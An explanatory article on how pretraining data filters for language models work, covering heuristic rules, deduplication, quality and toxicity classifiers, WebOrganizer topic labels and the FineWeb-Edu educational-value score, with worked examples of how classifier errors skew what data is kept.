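# How classifier errors shape what pretraining filters keep

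## How automated classifiers decide which web pages a model learns from

Pretraining filters are the rules and classifiers that determine which web pages enter a large language model's training data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and behave as an assistant. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from pretraining, and most pretraining text comes from the web.

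Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but most open training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates from 2007. Much of the archive is useless for training, including menus, advertising, strings of keywords, gibberish, and articles duplicated across many sites. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of pages, so developers sort them with software, which makes mistakes. To study those mistakes, researchers either audit a filter by comparing the pages it removes with the pages it keeps, or train models on differently filtered text and measure whether the models differ. An audit can show that a filter skews the data, but researchers need a training experiment to show that the skew affects the model.

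### One page's route into the training data

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest public accounts of what happens to a web page, such as a sexual-health clinic's advice on contraception, when a developer filters training data. The institute is a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data along with its models. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, and about 3.15 billion of them, roughly one in eighty, contributed text to the final training run.

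A web page arrives as HTML, the code from which a browser builds a layout. An extraction tool removes the code and should also remove menus and cookie notices. The choice of tool affects the model. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that this version kept too much menu text when they were building FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They trained one model on the supplied text and an otherwise identical one on text they had extracted themselves, and the second model was clearly better.

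The next checks take little compute. The Olmo team compared each page's address with a list of spam and adult sites, a check that could wrongly remove a clinic's page if its address contains a word associated with those sites. They also dropped pages that were very short or very long, full of symbols, repetitive, or marked by common spam phrases. A fastText language classifier then kept the pages with English text. FastText models are small, fast classifiers that use the words and word fragments in a text and largely ignore their order. FineWeb's language check requires an English score of at least 0.65, so a clinic page that alternates between English and Spanish could fail. By the end of these steps, the Olmo team had removed 84.6% of their documents and had 38.8 billion left.

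Rules of this kind look neutral but favor pages of ordinary prose. Penedo and colleagues drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters sit in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A clinic page with more opening hours, prices and phone numbers than sentences is more likely to fail these tests. The team found the cut-offs by comparing a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl and looking for values more common in the worse one. That gave 16 candidate rules, and they kept the three that improved benchmark scores most. Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. An older rule from C4, an early web dataset from Google, deleted every line without closing punctuation, which alone removed around 30% of tokens.

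Deduplication comes next. In the Olmo pipeline, removing exact copies cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A final pass removed long passages repeated across pages, which cut the remaining text by 14% and left 9.7 billion documents.

Near-copy detection also has a soft threshold. FineWeb's method breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any group match. If *s* is the proportion of the distinct sequences across two pages that appear in both, each fingerprint matches with probability *s*, so the chance that the pages count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This chance is about 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and more than 99.9% when it is 0.9. A clinic's page that reproduces a standard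 health-service leaflet and adds the clinic's address may therefore be removed as a duplicate.

Deduplication can also make a dataset worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots at once, the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. The team trained one model on the remaining tenth of a 2013 snapshot and another on text discarded from it, and the model trained on the discarded text was better. The remaining text contained more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords, presumably because pages worth reading tend to reappear in later crawls. The team went back to deduplicating each snapshot separately.

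The Olmo team gave each page that got this far one of 24 topic labels, then ranked the pages within each topic by a quality score and cut each ranking into twenty equal bands, making 480 bins. A single quality threshold for the whole web would remove a larger share of pages from topics whose pages tend to score low. Ranking within topics instead compares the clinic's page mainly with other health pages, provided its topic label is right.

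Many pipelines also include a toxicity check. *OLMo* (2024) describes how the pipeline for the Allen Institute's first models filtered text by language, quality and content before deduplicating it. The content filter combined rules with a classifier for toxic text. The main account in *Olmo 3* lists a web filter for adult-site addresses but no toxicity classifier. However, "Adult Content" is one of its 24 topics, so the team could still reduce that material at the last stage.

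That last stage is sampling, which sets how often the model trains on each page. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures of topics and sources. They fitted equations that predict test performance from the mixture, then solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. It had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic, they repeated the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages were dropped and the top 5% appeared seven times. The clinic's page can therefore appear anywhere from zero to seven times, depending on two labels that no person has checked.

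### Three ways to build a classifier

The simplest classifier is a blocklist, which removes a page or sends it for a closer check if the page contains a listed word. C4's creators discarded any page that contained a word from their list. A blocklist takes very little compute and anyone can read it, but it ignores context. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two lists over samples of Common Crawl and flagged every sentence with a match. With C4's list, the most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". With a list derived from HateBase, a database of hate-speech terms, they included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A sexual health clinic's page is therefore likely to match the first list, and an ordinary biography is likely to match the second.

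Other classifiers learn from a reference set, a small collection that the developer assumes to be good. The developer trains a model to distinguish this set from ordinary web pages. A new page's score is the model's estimate of how likely the page is to belong with the reference set. OpenAI built the filter for GPT-3 this way, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as the reference set. DCLM, an open project on dataset curation, trained a fastText model in the same way, using instruction-style answers and posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum.

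This procedure doesn't define quality. The ordinary pile contains plenty of good pages, and the classifier learns whatever separates the piles, which may be vocabulary, format, subject or tone. What the filter keeps therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two such filters and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed from the same samples. The filter that used Wikipedia as its reference removed between 11% and 17% of mentions, depending on the group of people. The filter that used pages popular on Reddit removed between 33% and 45%.

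The third method uses teacher labels. The developer writes grading instructions, has a large language model grade a sample of pages, and trains a small model to reproduce the grades, because running the large model over billions of pages would cost too much. In the FineWeb-Edu filter, a small model imitates the scores from 0 to 5 that a Llama 3 model gave pages for educational value, and the filter keeps pages that score 3 or more. Written instructions provide an explicit standard, which a reference set lacks, but the small model inherits the teacher's misjudgments and adds its own. Imitation can go through more than one round. To save time, the Olmo team trained a fastText model to copy the larger models that had been assigning topic labels.

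Many toxicity classifiers are trained the same way, except that people supply the labels instead of a teacher model. The classifier in the Allen Institute's earlier pipeline was trained on the Jigsaw dataset, which contains online comments that human raters had marked for toxicity. Comments are short and often quarrelsome, but a classifier trained on them also has to score clinic pages, novels and court records.

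### Two kinds of error, and why rare things are hard to find

A filter can wrongly remove pages that belong in the training data or wrongly keep pages that don't. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" cause confusion here because a toxicity filter flags pages to remove them, while a quality filter flags pages to keep them.

Most classifiers output a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score at which the filter switches between keeping and removing a page. Moving the threshold so that the filter wrongly removes fewer pages makes it wrongly keep more, and vice versa. Precision is the share of flagged pages that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of pages deserving a flag that the filter flagged. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. All three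 measures require a set of correct answers for comparison. If those answers are labels from a large teacher model, a high F1 score shows that the small model agrees with the teacher but doesn't show whether the teacher was right.

A filter's precision, the share of flagged pages that are actually harmful, depends heavily on how common harmful pages are. If 1% of a billion pages are harmful, a filter that flags 95% of the harmful pages and 5% of the rest will flag 59 million pages, of which only about 16% are harmful.

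| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million harmful pages | 9.5 million | 0.5 million (wrongly kept) |
| 990 million harmless pages | 49.5 million (wrongly removed) | 940.5 million |

The filter removes 59 million pages, of which 9.5 million are harmful, so its precision is about 16%. Its F1 score is about 0.28, although it judges 95% of all pages correctly. If 10% of the pages were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 68%. With the original share of harmful pages, the developer would have to cut wrongful removals from 5% of harmless pages to just under 1% to reach even 50% precision.

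The filter can still be useful. It reduces the share of harmful pages from 1% to about 0.05% and removes only 5% of the harmless ones. A developer with text to spare may think the result is well worth that loss, but whether it is depends on which 49.5 million harmless pages the filter removes.

If the pages a classifier wrongly removes are a random draw, every subject and every community loses about 5% of its pages, and the model trains on slightly less text from the same distribution. Random errors mostly just reduce the amount of data, and the Olmo team had a pool about three times as large as the set of web pages it used. The loss matters more where text is already scarce.

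Systematic errors fall on particular kinds of page. Suppose that half of the wrongly removed pages, 24.75 million, come from a group of 50 million pages on sexual health. The filter then removes about half of that group but fewer than 3% of the other harmless pages. The totals in the table, precision, recall and the F1 score all stay the same, but the model trains on about half as much sexual-health text as it would have without these errors. Collecting more pages does not correct the imbalance, because the same filter will remove similar shares of the new ones.

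Small biases also compound when filters run one after another. If four filters each keep 90% of ordinary pages but 70% of the pages in some dialect, 66% of the ordinary pages survive and only 24% of the dialect pages. This calculation assumes that the filters err independently. Filters with similar training data might reject the same pages, in which case the combined loss would be smaller.

Classifiers built for the same purpose can disagree about which text to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied three toxicity classifiers to the same material. Google's Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, the open-source tool profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the Jigsaw-trained fastText model flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText model flagged, so the two tools both flagged about 950 sentences and disagreed on about 2,900 others. Different thresholds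 may explain some of the gap, but a gap this wide means that the choice of tool strongly affects which text is removed.

Some of the disagreement is systematic. In the same audit, the fastText classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, a threefold difference that would not show up in an overall error rate. Both rates are small, and the method covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database.

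A quality filter is also a poor substitute for a toxicity filter, because hateful text can be well written. The Wikipedia-based filter in that audit kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged.

Developers rarely count errors of either kind across a whole pipeline, since nobody has the correct labels for billions of pages. Instead, they judge a filter by the performance of models trained on the pages it keeps. To compare design choices, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models, two for each version of the data, and compared average scores on eight benchmarks of common sense, reading and school knowledge. This is far more careful than picking thresholds by eye, but it does not measure what models learn about subjects outside the benchmarks. If a filter removed most writing about Nigerian local politics, for example, there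 would be no reason to expect the average score to fall.

### What developers disclose

The companies that make the most widely used models say very little about how they filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found eight broad strategies against harmful text, from word lists to human review. They found no mention of a strategy for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Most developers did not release the code needed to repeat their filtering, and more recent reports were often vaguer.

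Disclosures from 2025 and 2026 describe filtering only in general terms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl as a source and mentions "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering", the same phrase OpenAI used for GPT-5.2. For illegal content, it also lists keyword rules and model-based classifiers. It gives no thresholds or error rates. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl, and describes the removal of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering in a single sentence.

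Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic no points for disclosing the methods, purposes or techniques of its data processing, and notes the company's explanation that the details are proprietary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score across the industry fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the most opaque subjects.

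New laws have not changed much so far. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's section on data processing as covering copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. A provider can complete that section without explaining how it scores quality or balances topics. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers cleaning and filtering, but requires only a high-level summary. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) calls the early responses broad and vague, and points out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose as little as possible.

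Developers can make their data preparation public. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) released *Apertus*, a Swiss-built family of models, together with the scripts that prepared the data, including the filters for toxic text and personal information.

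## Topic labels: the WebOrganizer taxonomy and the topics that filters favour

The 24 topic labels in the Olmo 3 pipeline come from WebOrganizer, a scheme for cataloging web pages that Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) presented in *Organize the Web*. Early training collections combined known sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and books, so developers could decide how much of each to include. Common Crawl is a single collection of uncataloged pages. WebOrganizer gives each page a topic (its subject) and a format (the kind of page it is). A research paper on contraception would be labeled Health and Academic Writing, and a pharmacy's sales page Health and Product Page. Developers can use these labels to measure how much of each topic the data contains and adjust the proportions.

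### How WebOrganizer labels a page

The team drew up 24 broad topics and 24 formats by hand after comparing existing catalogs, including Google's advertising categories and a volunteer-run web directory. They used Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, to sort sample pages into these categories, then read the results and revised the definitions. They put rare subjects into larger groups, so mathematics belongs to Science & Technology, and farming and mining belong to Industrial. Where the model's answers were uncertain, the team merged two categories or wrote a rule for choosing between them.

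Some WebOrganizer topics include pages that a reader might not expect. History covers geography, archaeology and detailed descriptions of tourist destinations, so a developer who doubles the share of History will also get more of these descriptions. Literature includes philosophy and linguistics. Health insurance belongs to Finance & Business, and social issues belong to Politics.

For each page, Llama-3.1-405B received the URL, up to 50,000 characters of text, the 24 topic definitions in random order and five worked examples of borderline cases. It then output a single letter for the topic. The team recorded the model's probability for each of the 24 letters, so a borderline page could be labelled 50% Health and 40% Politics.

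These probabilities became the teacher labels for a 140-million-parameter classifier. It learned first from a million pages labelled by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, then from 80,000 pages labelled by the 405B model. A second classifier handles formats in the same way.

Wettig and colleagues ran both classifiers over 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, after rule-based cleaning and deduplication. Entertainment was the largest topic, with 8.1% of tokens, and Science & Technology had 4.1%. Among formats, personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text and academic writing 2.7%. Knowing a page's topic reveals little about its format. The association between the two sets of labels was about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (redundant).

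### How often the labels are right

On a validation set of 10,000 pages, the topic classifier agreed with Llama-3.1-405B 93.5% of the time, and the format classifier 91.8%. The lowest agreement for any single category was 87.1% among topics and 80.5% among formats. But these figures cover only pages where Llama gave its answer a probability of at least 75%, which excludes the harder pages (14% for topic and 21% for format). If the topic classifier matched Llama on half of the excluded pages, its overall agreement would be about 87%.

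Some disagreement between the two models is unavoidable because the large model isn't fully consistent. When the team reshuffled the categories and examples, the large model gave the same topic label on 98% of the confident pages. Most of the 6.5% disagreement therefore comes from the small classifier.

Wettig and colleagues don't say which topic the classifier labels least accurately or which pairs of topics it confuses most often. Their rules for borderline cases suggest that it may confuse Health with Finance & Business on pages about insurance, Travel with History on pages about tourist sites, and Crime & Law with Politics on pages about legislation. Without a breakdown of the errors, it is unclear whether they are random or concentrated in one kind of page.

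Agreement with a large model is also weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement with a person. When Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) adapted WebOrganizer's topics in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, they had a Romanian student label 100 pages, half of them Romanian and half translations from English, and compared those labels with the answers of twelve language models. No model matched the student's topic on more than 73% of pages. The sample is tiny, Llama-3.1-405B wasn't among the twelve, and the student may have made mistakes too. Still, the result suggests that much of the uncertainty is about which topic is correct.

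Finer topics are harder still to label. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 23.6 billion pages from the company Essential AI, sorts pages into a library-style classification with three levels, for example science, then mathematics, then algebra. Its developers compared their labeling model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 2,000 random pages. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected), where "expected" is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa was 0.88 for the broadest level, 0.81 for the middle one and 0.64 for the finest. The scoring was generous, because each model could give a page two labels and one label in common counted as agreement.

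### Pages about several subjects

A page about a court ruling on contraception concerns law, health and politics. WebOrganizer instructs the model to pick the most prominent topic. The classifier's output preserves some of the ambiguity, but Wettig and colleagues kept only the top topic when they labeled the corpus, so a page scored 50% Health and 40% Politics counts entirely as Health.

Because each page gets only one label, for its top topic, subjects that mostly appear alongside others, such as statistics in medical papers, look rarer than they are. Filtering decisions based on that label also affect everything else on the page. If a developer removes Sports & Fitness pages, the training data loses what those pages contain about injuries, contracts or racism. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest multiple labels as a future improvement.

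*Essential-Web v1.0* allows an optional second topic label. It applied its labels to FineMath 3+, a collection that other researchers had built with a classifier made to find useful mathematics. Only 61.9% of the pages had mathematics as either their first or second topic. Many of the others were about physics, economics or engineering. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since an economics page full of equations is still an economics page. But a developer who selected pages by the mathematics label would miss 38% of what the specialized classifier had kept.

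The same label performed far better on pages from mostly mathematical websites. The developers tested it on 16,199 pages from 42 websites that people had judged to be at least 90% mathematical. It caught 98.0% of these pages while selecting only 0.5% of a sample of 104.6 million pages. A simple fastText classifier had to keep 47.9% of the sample to catch as many. Topic labels seem to work well for sites devoted to a subject, but much less well when the subject appears within material about another subject.

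### What label errors do to a data mixture

Label errors matter more when a developer uses the labels to set a data mixture. Suppose 10% of pages are about science and all pages are equally long. The classifier finds 80% of the science pages and mislabels 2% of the others as science. It therefore labels 9.8% of all pages as science, 8% correctly and 1.8% wrongly.

The developer wants three times as much science and raises the labeled science pages from 9.8% of the original pool to 30% of the training data. Each of those pages appears 30 ÷ 9.8 = 3.06 times as often as in the original pool. Every other page appears 70 ÷ 90.2 = 0.78 times as often, including the science pages that the classifier missed.

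| Pages | Share of the pool | Multiplier | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, labeled science | 8.0% | 3.06 | 24.5% |
| Other, labeled science | 1.8% | 3.06 | 5.5% |
| Science, labeled other | 2.0% | 0.78 | 1.6% |
| Other, labeled other | 88.2% | 0.78 | 68.4% |

The true share of science is about 26% (24.5% + 1.6%) instead of 30%. A developer who knew the error rates could fix this modest shortfall by raising labeled science to 35%. The difference between individual pages is much larger, since the model trains on a missed science page about a quarter as often as on a recognized one. Raising labeled science to 35% would correct the total but reduce that ratio to a fifth.

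As with wrongly removed pages, the errors matter more if they are systematic. Suppose that a tenth of the science pages come from one region, where authors write in a style rare in the classifier's training data. The classifier recognizes 35% of those pages and 85% of the rest. It still finds 80% of science pages overall, and every number in the table stays the same, but the region's share of the science text falls from 10% to about 6%. WebOrganizer has no label for region, so the topic counts would not show the loss.

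Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave topic labels even more influence in *ToReMi*, a method that adjusts the weight of each text during training. They grouped texts by meaning and had a Llama model choose topics for each cluster from 100 keywords, so every text in a cluster received the same labels. For the first 4,000 training steps, a topic gained weight if the model being trained predicted its texts worse than average. After that, such topics lost weight, on the theory that text still hard to predict by then is mostly noise. Topic weights could range from 0.1 to 5.

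In one of their tests, they scrambled the letters of every text labeled Technology, and the method improved the model's average score, as the theory predicted. But text from a small region or an unusual dialect may also stay hard to predict because there is so little of it, and the method would reduce its weight too. On ordinary data, the model, which had only 124 million parameters, did better on tests of grammar and sentiment but worse on some others.

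### Quality filters change the topics too

Quality filtering can change the topic mixture without using topic labels, because a single quality threshold keeps a larger share of pages on subjects that tend to score high. Wettig and colleagues measured this effect for FineWeb-Edu's educational-value filter and DCLM's reference-set filter. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised Science & Technology from 4.1% of the text to 15.8% and cut Entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. DCLM's filter raised Science & Technology to 8.4% and Entertainment to 8.8%.

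The filters also changed the mix of formats. Compared with the unfiltered text, FineWeb-Edu's selection had 4.2 times the share of encyclopedia-style articles and a tenth the share of user reviews. DCLM's filter roughly tripled the shares of question-and-answer forums and creative writing, and cut the share of product pages to a quarter of its former level.

The team then tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from these shifts. They used each filter to select the highest-scoring pages from the 200-billion-token corpus and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of the selection. For comparison, they matched each selection's shares of topics and formats with randomly drawn pages, without using the filter to choose individual pages.

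A model trained on random pages averaged 51.6% on nine benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu's selection raised that to 54.2%, and an imitation that copied its mix of topics and formats reached 53.8%, or 84% of the gain. DCLM's filter scored 55.1% and its imitation 52.8%, which is only 35% of the gain. DCLM's filter apparently gets more of its benefit than FineWeb-Edu's does from choosing better pages within each topic and format.

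The 84% figure is approximate. FineWeb-Edu's whole gain is 2.6 percentage points, so a 0.3-point change in the imitation's score would shift the figure by about 12 percentage points. Reaching 84% also required copying topic and format shares together, since topics alone recovered 29% of the gain and formats alone 33%. The contrast between the two filters is still large.

The imitation also did less harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 12.1 on unfiltered web pages for the model trained on random pages, 12.9 for the one trained on the imitation and 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection. The imitation thus achieved most of the benchmark gain with about a third of the increase in perplexity.

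### Two benchmarks that reward different topics

Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixtures for two widely used benchmarks. Their method was much like the Olmo team's and used 512 tiny models for topics and another 512 for formats. They capped each category at 6.5 times its original share.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The best mixture for it had far more science, health and history. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday activity, taken from video captions or WikiHow. The best mixture for this benchmark had more text on homes, sports and fashion, and 5.7 times as many tutorials. The table shows each topic's share as a multiple of its share in the unfiltered text.

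| Topic | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 6.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| History | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Health | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Entertainment | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Home & Hobbies | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sports & Fitness | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion & Beauty | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

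Science & Technology came close to the limit of 6.5 in the MMLU mixture, so the search might have chosen more of it without the limit. Labeling errors also matter more when a mixture is this uneven. In the MMLU mixture, the model would train on a page about sports injuries more than a hundred times as often if the page were labeled Health rather than Sports & Fitness.

Training larger models confirmed the conflict. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on random pages scored 30.3% on MMLU and 57.5% on HellaSwag. Choosing topics for MMLU changed these scores to 32.3% and 52.7%, while choosing topics for HellaSwag changed them to 30.1% and 60.1%. MMLU questions have four options, so all of these models did only slightly better than guessing. The right mixture for a much larger model might be different.

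Because developers judge filters by benchmark scores, their idea of "high quality" depends on which benchmarks they choose. FineWeb-Edu's filter changes the mix of topics in roughly the way that suits MMLU, but its selection scores 56.0% on HellaSwag, which is worse than random pages. If HellaSwag were the only test, the filter would appear to lower the quality of the data.

Quality filters still help when the mix of topics and formats is fixed. Wettig and colleagues set the shares of topics and formats to suit both benchmarks. When they filled those shares with random pages, the average score was 54.6%. When they used the pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter scored highest, the average rose to 56.2%, and HellaSwag rose to 62.5%. With the same shares, DCLM's filter did about as well, averaging 56.1%.

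*Essential-Web v1.0* reports a similar benefit from combining the two. On the science and engineering questions in MMLU, a 2.3-billion-parameter model scored 27.7% when its training continued on DCLM's dataset, and 29.1% when it continued instead on pages selected by subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. Applying DCLM's filter to those pages as well raised the score to 34.5%.

### Food pages in Romanian and English

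Two filters can also treat the same topic differently when they use the same definition of quality. Negoiță and colleagues translated the FineWeb-Edu grading instructions into Romanian and had Google's Gemma-3-12B grade more than a million Romanian pages. They trained a small classifier on the grades, kept pages that scored at least 3.5 out of 5, and compared the topics before and after filtering with those in the English data.

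Food & Dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered Romanian and English text. The Romanian filter increased that share, and the English filter reduced it. After filtering, the Romanian data also had more finance and business than the English data, and much less science and technology.

The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. The filters had different teacher models, and the food pages themselves may differ, for example if one language has more detailed recipes and the other more restaurant listings. Each language also had its own topic classifier, so some of the difference may come from the labels. The English result is fairly secure, though, because Wettig and colleagues independently found that FineWeb-Edu's filter cuts Food & Dining to 0.4 times its original share.

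The Romanian filter still worked by the usual standard of benchmark scores. The team continued training Llama-2-7B on the filtered pages, and it beat the same model trained on unfiltered pages on Romanian versions of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, though they ran each experiment only once. The Romanian filter, which kept more food pages, raised the HellaSwag score, whereas the English filter lowered it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the food pages.

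### Selecting by several labels at once

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with many labels. It describes a set of small models that label 18 properties of a page, including reasoning depth, commercial bias and the countries it concerns. Some properties allow several answers, so a page can belong to more than one of 37 business sectors. The instructions also separate a page's language from the places it concerns, so a Spanish-language page about Asian markets doesn't count as Latin American.

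Idahl and colleagues used these labels to examine Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia dataset that sorts pages into five quality tiers. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the "high" tier still contained marketing copy, thin text and incomplete pages. The researchers checked their labels against Gemini 3 Pro's instead of human ones, so their models may make the same mistakes as Gemini. They haven't yet trained a language model on pages chosen using the labels.

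Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran training experiments in *Unlocking Latent Value*. They looked for useful pages below the top band of a private web corpus divided into 200 quality bands. They used most of the labels from *Essential-Web v1.0* and added two, one for how quickly a page goes out of date and one for how closely it is tied to a particular place or culture. After testing individual labels, they built 12 combinations from the best ones. The winning combination kept pages that required some education, contained at least intermediate reasoning and would never go out of date. Only 10.3% of the text in bands 191 to 199 met all three criteria.

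The measure was answer loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The model trained on the selected pages had a loss 10.9% lower on a set of mathematics problems and 13.7% lower on two coding tests than a model trained on the unfiltered top band. Even pages from bands 150 to 190, which developers often discard, gave a lower loss on coding than the top band after the same selection. The team chose the best combination using the same five benchmarks on which it reported the gains, so the improvement on other tests could be smaller.

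On MMLU, however, which tests general knowledge, models trained on the selected pages scored slightly lower than those trained on the top band, and some of the strictest combinations did worse than no selection. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to a loss of breadth, because strict filters remove many kinds of page that contain facts.

None of the 12 combinations uses topic, but they still change the subject matter. News and editorials make up 88.9% of the text with the most time-sensitive label, while reference and educational pages make up 84.3% of the text that never goes out of date, so filtering for lasting relevance comes close to filtering out news. The label for place and culture has a similar effect. Its labeling instructions list national laws, local customs and regional news among the examples of text to mark as local. Keeping only text with no ties to any region improved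 results in mathematics and coding but slightly worsened them on MMLU, which includes questions on law, social science and regional history.

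## An educational-value score: the FineWeb-Edu filter

The FineWeb-Edu filter selects pages that would be useful for teaching. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score about 460,000 FineWeb pages, then trained a small model to imitate its scores. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and shifted the data toward science and history. Models trained on those pages did much better on school and exam questions, and other developers copied the method. However, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that a page's score tends to rise when a language model rewrites it in the style of Wikipedia, even when the model is told not to change the facts.

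### How a page gets its score

The scoring instructions award points one at a time. A page gets the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it contains advertisements. It gets a second if it covers educational material but falls short of educational standards. The third point requires key concepts from school curricula and coherent text. The fourth is for something like a textbook chapter, with a "clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow. Llama writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total score.

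The definition of educational value therefore includes style. The description of a two-point page, one point short of the threshold, includes disorganized writing and a mix of educational and other material. Such a mix could be a clinic's page that explains contraceptives between a booking form and a price list. The instructions also favor simple material. Penedo and colleagues asked about teaching up to "grade school" because they didn't want Llama to prefer pages like research paper abstracts.

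Hugging Face, which built the dataset, reports in *FineWeb* that it also tried two Mixtral models as teachers, and a jury of those two and Llama 3, but found Llama 3 alone the most reliable.

The small model has a 110-million-parameter encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a linear formula that turns those numbers into a score. The team trained only the formula. The encoder can read at most 512 tokens and the published code discards the rest, so the first few hundred words determine a long page's score. The team then rounded each score to a whole number, so pages that scored about 2.5 or higher before rounding passed the filter.

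### How closely the small model copies its teacher

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% for the small model on pages held out from training, treating Llama's scores as correct. The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, gives a full breakdown of the scores for 46,867 held-out pages. The table below groups those scores by whether they meet the threshold.

| | Small model keeps | Small model removes |
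|---|---|---|
| Llama scored 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 (wrongly removed) |
| Llama scored below 3 | 834 (wrongly kept) | 41,694 |

For kept pages, the small model's precision is 76% and its recall is 62%, which gives an F1 score of 0.68. The published F1 score of 82% is probably an average over kept and removed pages, since the score for removed pages is 0.97 and the mean of the two is 0.83. This average hides the model's main weakness, which is that it removes 38% of the pages its teacher would have kept.

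Most of these errors are close calls. The small model gave a score of 2, just below the cutoff, to 96% of the pages it wrongly removed. Llama had given the same score to 92% of the pages the small model wrongly kept. If these errors were random, their main effect would be a smaller dataset. The breakdown doesn't show whether they were, because it doesn't separate pages by subject or writing style. Hugging Face warns that the classifier may overfit to "academic looking content" at the higher scores.

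### The gains that made it popular

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion.

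A filter could achieve such gains by selecting pages that contain the test questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked for this by searching samples of four training collections for text from 12 benchmarks. Of the four, FineWeb-Edu overlapped most with MMLU, but the overlap consisted of similar wording in passages, not leaked answers.

With thresholds above 3, models improved further on knowledge and reasoning but got significantly worse at HellaSwag and at PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Even at 3, Hugging Face saw a slight loss on HellaSwag in the longer training run. The company also released a version with a threshold of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens.

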